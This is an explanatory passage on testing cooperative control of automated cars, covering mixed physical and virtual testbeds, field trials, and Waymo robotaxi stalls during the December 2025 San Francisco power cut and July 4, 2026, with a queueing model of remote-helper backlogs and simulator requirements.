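Physical and virtual cars can share the scene, so a laboratory with two robots can test a controller in denser traffic. A mistake does no damage because the car can only hit a virtual pedestrian. This makes the method attractive for reservation control, where cars pass close to one another at speed. In the earlier example with 4 m tiles, a car travelling at 20 m/s that arrives 0.2 seconds late is one tile behind its reserved position. A researcher could safely measure how often a physical car is that late.

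The physical cars can also improve the virtual ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the cars' recorded movements, because simple equations of motion omit tyre behaviour, friction and slack in the transmission. A researcher can then add many virtual copies of one car. However, a copy trained on a 1:10 car also reproduces any behaviour that a full-size car wouldn't share.

Full-size tests avoid that problem but need much more space and money. Measurements from even one real car can correct an important number in a model of thousands of cars, as the delays measured in Yu and colleagues' campus trial showed.

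A test with a physical car also requires the simulator to run in real time, because the car keeps moving while the program calculates. Liang and colleagues measured SUMO's speed at about 11,000 vehicle updates a second. At ten steps a second, that is enough to simulate only about 1,100 vehicles, which would cover a busy district around the test car but not a city.

### Trials at full size

Test tracks let real cars cooperate without endangering the public. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos describe Mcity, which the University of Michigan opened in 2015, as a 32-acre mock town with streets, tunnels and simulated pedestrians. Its area equals a square about 360 m on each side, which is large enough for several intersections but too small for a rush hour in which drivers choose between distant routes. To study how people react to automated cars, Cornell's laboratory also lets volunteers drive in CARLA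 with a virtual-reality headset.

Eco-driving at signals would be the easiest form of cooperative control to try on public roads, because it needs only one car and a feed of signal timings. But fuel use depends heavily on whether the car meets a red light. If fuel use on the same street varies by 30% from run to run, a researcher would need about 64 runs with eco-driving and 64 without to have a good chance of detecting a 15% saving. The two kinds of run would alternate so that both face similar traffic. Detecting a 5% saving would take almost 600 of each. Such a trial would measure the benefit to the test car and perhaps to the drivers behind it, but not the effect of every car driving this way, which produced the largest savings in the three-city simulation by Jayawardana and colleagues.

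Live trials with many cars require extensive planning. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of planning for a test of whether 100 partly automated cars could smooth stop-and-go traffic on a motorway near Nashville. The planners had to split the cars between two routes because turning all of them at the same exits would have added about 176 vehicles an hour to each traffic light on the way and probably caused long queues.

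### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies operate far larger fleets than any research trial has used, and these fleets show how a large number of automated cars can fail at many intersections at once. They don't test cooperative control, because the cars don't reserve space in intersections or coordinate with signals.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage also affected mobile networks, and Waymo's fleet in the city had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer.

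Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that a sharp rise in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The cars had coped well at first. Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told city supervisors, at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the trouble grew as the power cut continued into the evening. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

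*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is almost two on average for each of the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The city and Waymo later agreed that the company had relied too much on police and firefighters to move its cars.

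### A queue for remote helpers

The cars' method for crossing a dark signal worked thousands of times. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) similarly attributes it to too many requests for the people who answer them.

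As a hypothetical example, suppose each dark signal produces two requests a minute, and the company has 50 helpers who each need 30 seconds per request, so they can clear 100 requests a minute. They can keep up with one dark signal, or even 40. With 75 dark signals, 150 requests arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait ten minutes for an answer.

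Testing one dark intersection would not reveal this problem, and neither would simulating 75 of them separately if a helper was always free in each simulation. The problem can arise even when the intersections are far apart and exchange no traffic, because they share helpers.

The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car makes no new ones. If the fleet has 1,500 cars and each makes one request for every ten minutes of driving, requests start at 150 a minute and fall as cars stop. The backlog levels off at 500 cars, because the 1,000 cars still moving make 100 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can clear.

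Stopped cars can also create more requests by blocking other cars. If this makes each moving car ask for help every five minutes instead of every ten, the backlog levels off at 1,000 cars, or two thirds of the fleet. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some of the real robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth car's request doesn't help until the first has moved. A helper who sees each car as a separate case may not know which one to free.

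Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. In the example with 75 signals, cutting requests by just over a third would prevent the backlog without adding helpers, but more cars would cross without a human check. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes this as a difficult choice between being cautious, which can obstruct traffic, and driving through so that others can move.

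The mobile network may also have contributed, but in its account Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because hiring another 25 helpers would make no difference if the network could carry only 100 requests a minute.

Reservation control could fail in a similar way, because cars wait until their reservations are confirmed. If all the intersections in a district depended on one data centre or mobile network, an outage could stop every car in the district.

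### The gridlock of July 4

Waymo's cars stalled again on July 4, 2026, this time without a power cut. Dozens got stuck in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing crowds and traffic on July 4th, then blocked key streets and stopped traffic. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Uber had also written to the city blaming Waymo. Uber competes with Waymo for passengers, so its letter is weak evidence. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

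A car with an empty battery is harder to deal with than one waiting for a helper to answer its request. A helper can release the waiting car in seconds, but a car without charge needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. Each car that runs out of charge also lengthens the jam while other cars' batteries run down. It's unclear whether a shortage of chargers played any part on July 4. But if a fleet charges at a few depots, one blocked street near a depot could keep many cars from charging.

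### Officers who direct traffic by hand

During the December power cut, congestion also forced police officers to direct traffic by hand, according to Waymo. In November 2026, the company recalled its cars because they could mishandle that situation.

The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A car that stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped. One car followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The regulator's notice applies to software from before September 17, according to Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车*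 (2026), so the corrected version probably took several weeks to reach the whole fleet.

Autonomous cars face other difficulties besides losing sight of an officer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the detour leads to a road where the car isn't allowed to drive. Human drivers handle such cases by reading faces and gestures, or by following the car in front.

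Here the cars share software rather than helpers, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas human drivers who lose sight of an officer will react in various ways. This may cause one collision at a single intersection, but it could cause several on the same evening during a power cut with officers at dozens of intersections. However, one software update can correct every car.

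The second recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already stopped using freeways throughout the United States, which moved its trips to ordinary streets. A fault on one kind of road can therefore increase the number of robotaxis at intersections elsewhere. A simulation with fixed routes would not reproduce this effect.

### Missing comparisons and missing data

None of these incidents had a control group, so nobody knows how bad the traffic would have been on December 20 if human drivers had carried the same passengers through the dark intersections. Waymo names the power cut and the number of dark signals as the main causes of the gridlock. That may well be true, but the stalled cars may still have made the gridlock much worse.

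The count of 1,600 stoppages is inconclusive because there is no equivalent count for human drivers. It also can't be converted into delay, because a car that stops for three minutes may delay nobody if it is beside the kerb, but can hold up traffic on four roads if it is in the middle of an intersection.

Outsiders depend on the company for most of the figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo did not say how many cars had stalled or provide a timeline at a January 2026 meeting with the state regulator. Its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. City officials had the number of stoppages by March, but even a complete record of one night of failures would leave out the evenings when the fleet kept running. Data from the Super Bowl and the World Cup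 games would help, because if those crowds were as large as the one on July 4 and the cars kept moving, something more specific than heavy traffic caused the July 4 failures.

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash statistics don't measure how often cars block traffic. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain may avoid crashes and still block a street, so both stoppages are consistent with a good crash record.

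### What a simulator would need to reproduce them

After the power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some kind of proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Lurie later called on companies to "prove it before you deploy it". No city will switch off a third of its traffic lights for a test, so much of that proof would have to come from simulation. The simulator would need several parts that studies of intersection control usually leave out.

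| Part | What it has to represent |
|---|---|
| Signals | Many signals that go dark together, with officers directing traffic at some of them |
| Requests for help | When a car asks, and where it stands while it waits |
| Remote helpers | How many there are, how long each answer takes and which car they answer first |
| Mobile network | Delays and lost connections as masts lose power or more people use them |
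| Batteries and recovery | Remaining charge, places at chargers, and tow trucks that travel through the same traffic |
| Fleet management | When the company stops accepting trips and where it sends the cars |
| Other road users | Drivers who pass a stalled car or choose another route, and crowds on foot |

A traffic simulator could model robotaxis stopping at dark traffic signals without using camera images. It could give each robotaxi a probability of requesting help at a dark signal, then hold it in its lane until a simulated helper answers. About 1,000 robotaxis and a pool of helpers would add little computing time to a city model. The intersections have to be realistic, though, because the simplified ones in fast city simulators would remove the blockages that the researcher wants to study.

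Such a model would be harder to fit than to build, because Waymo's December account gives the number of dark signals its cars crossed but not the number of requests, the number of helpers or the time they took to answer. Without those figures, a researcher could reproduce 1,600 stoppages by assuming too few helpers, a weak mobile network or badly blocked streets, and each cause would need a different remedy. Hourly records would help to distinguish these causes, because a correct model should show the cars coping in the afternoon and failing in the evening without any change to its settings. The researcher could then add the crowds and road closures of July 4 and check whether the same model predicts where the cars got stuck.
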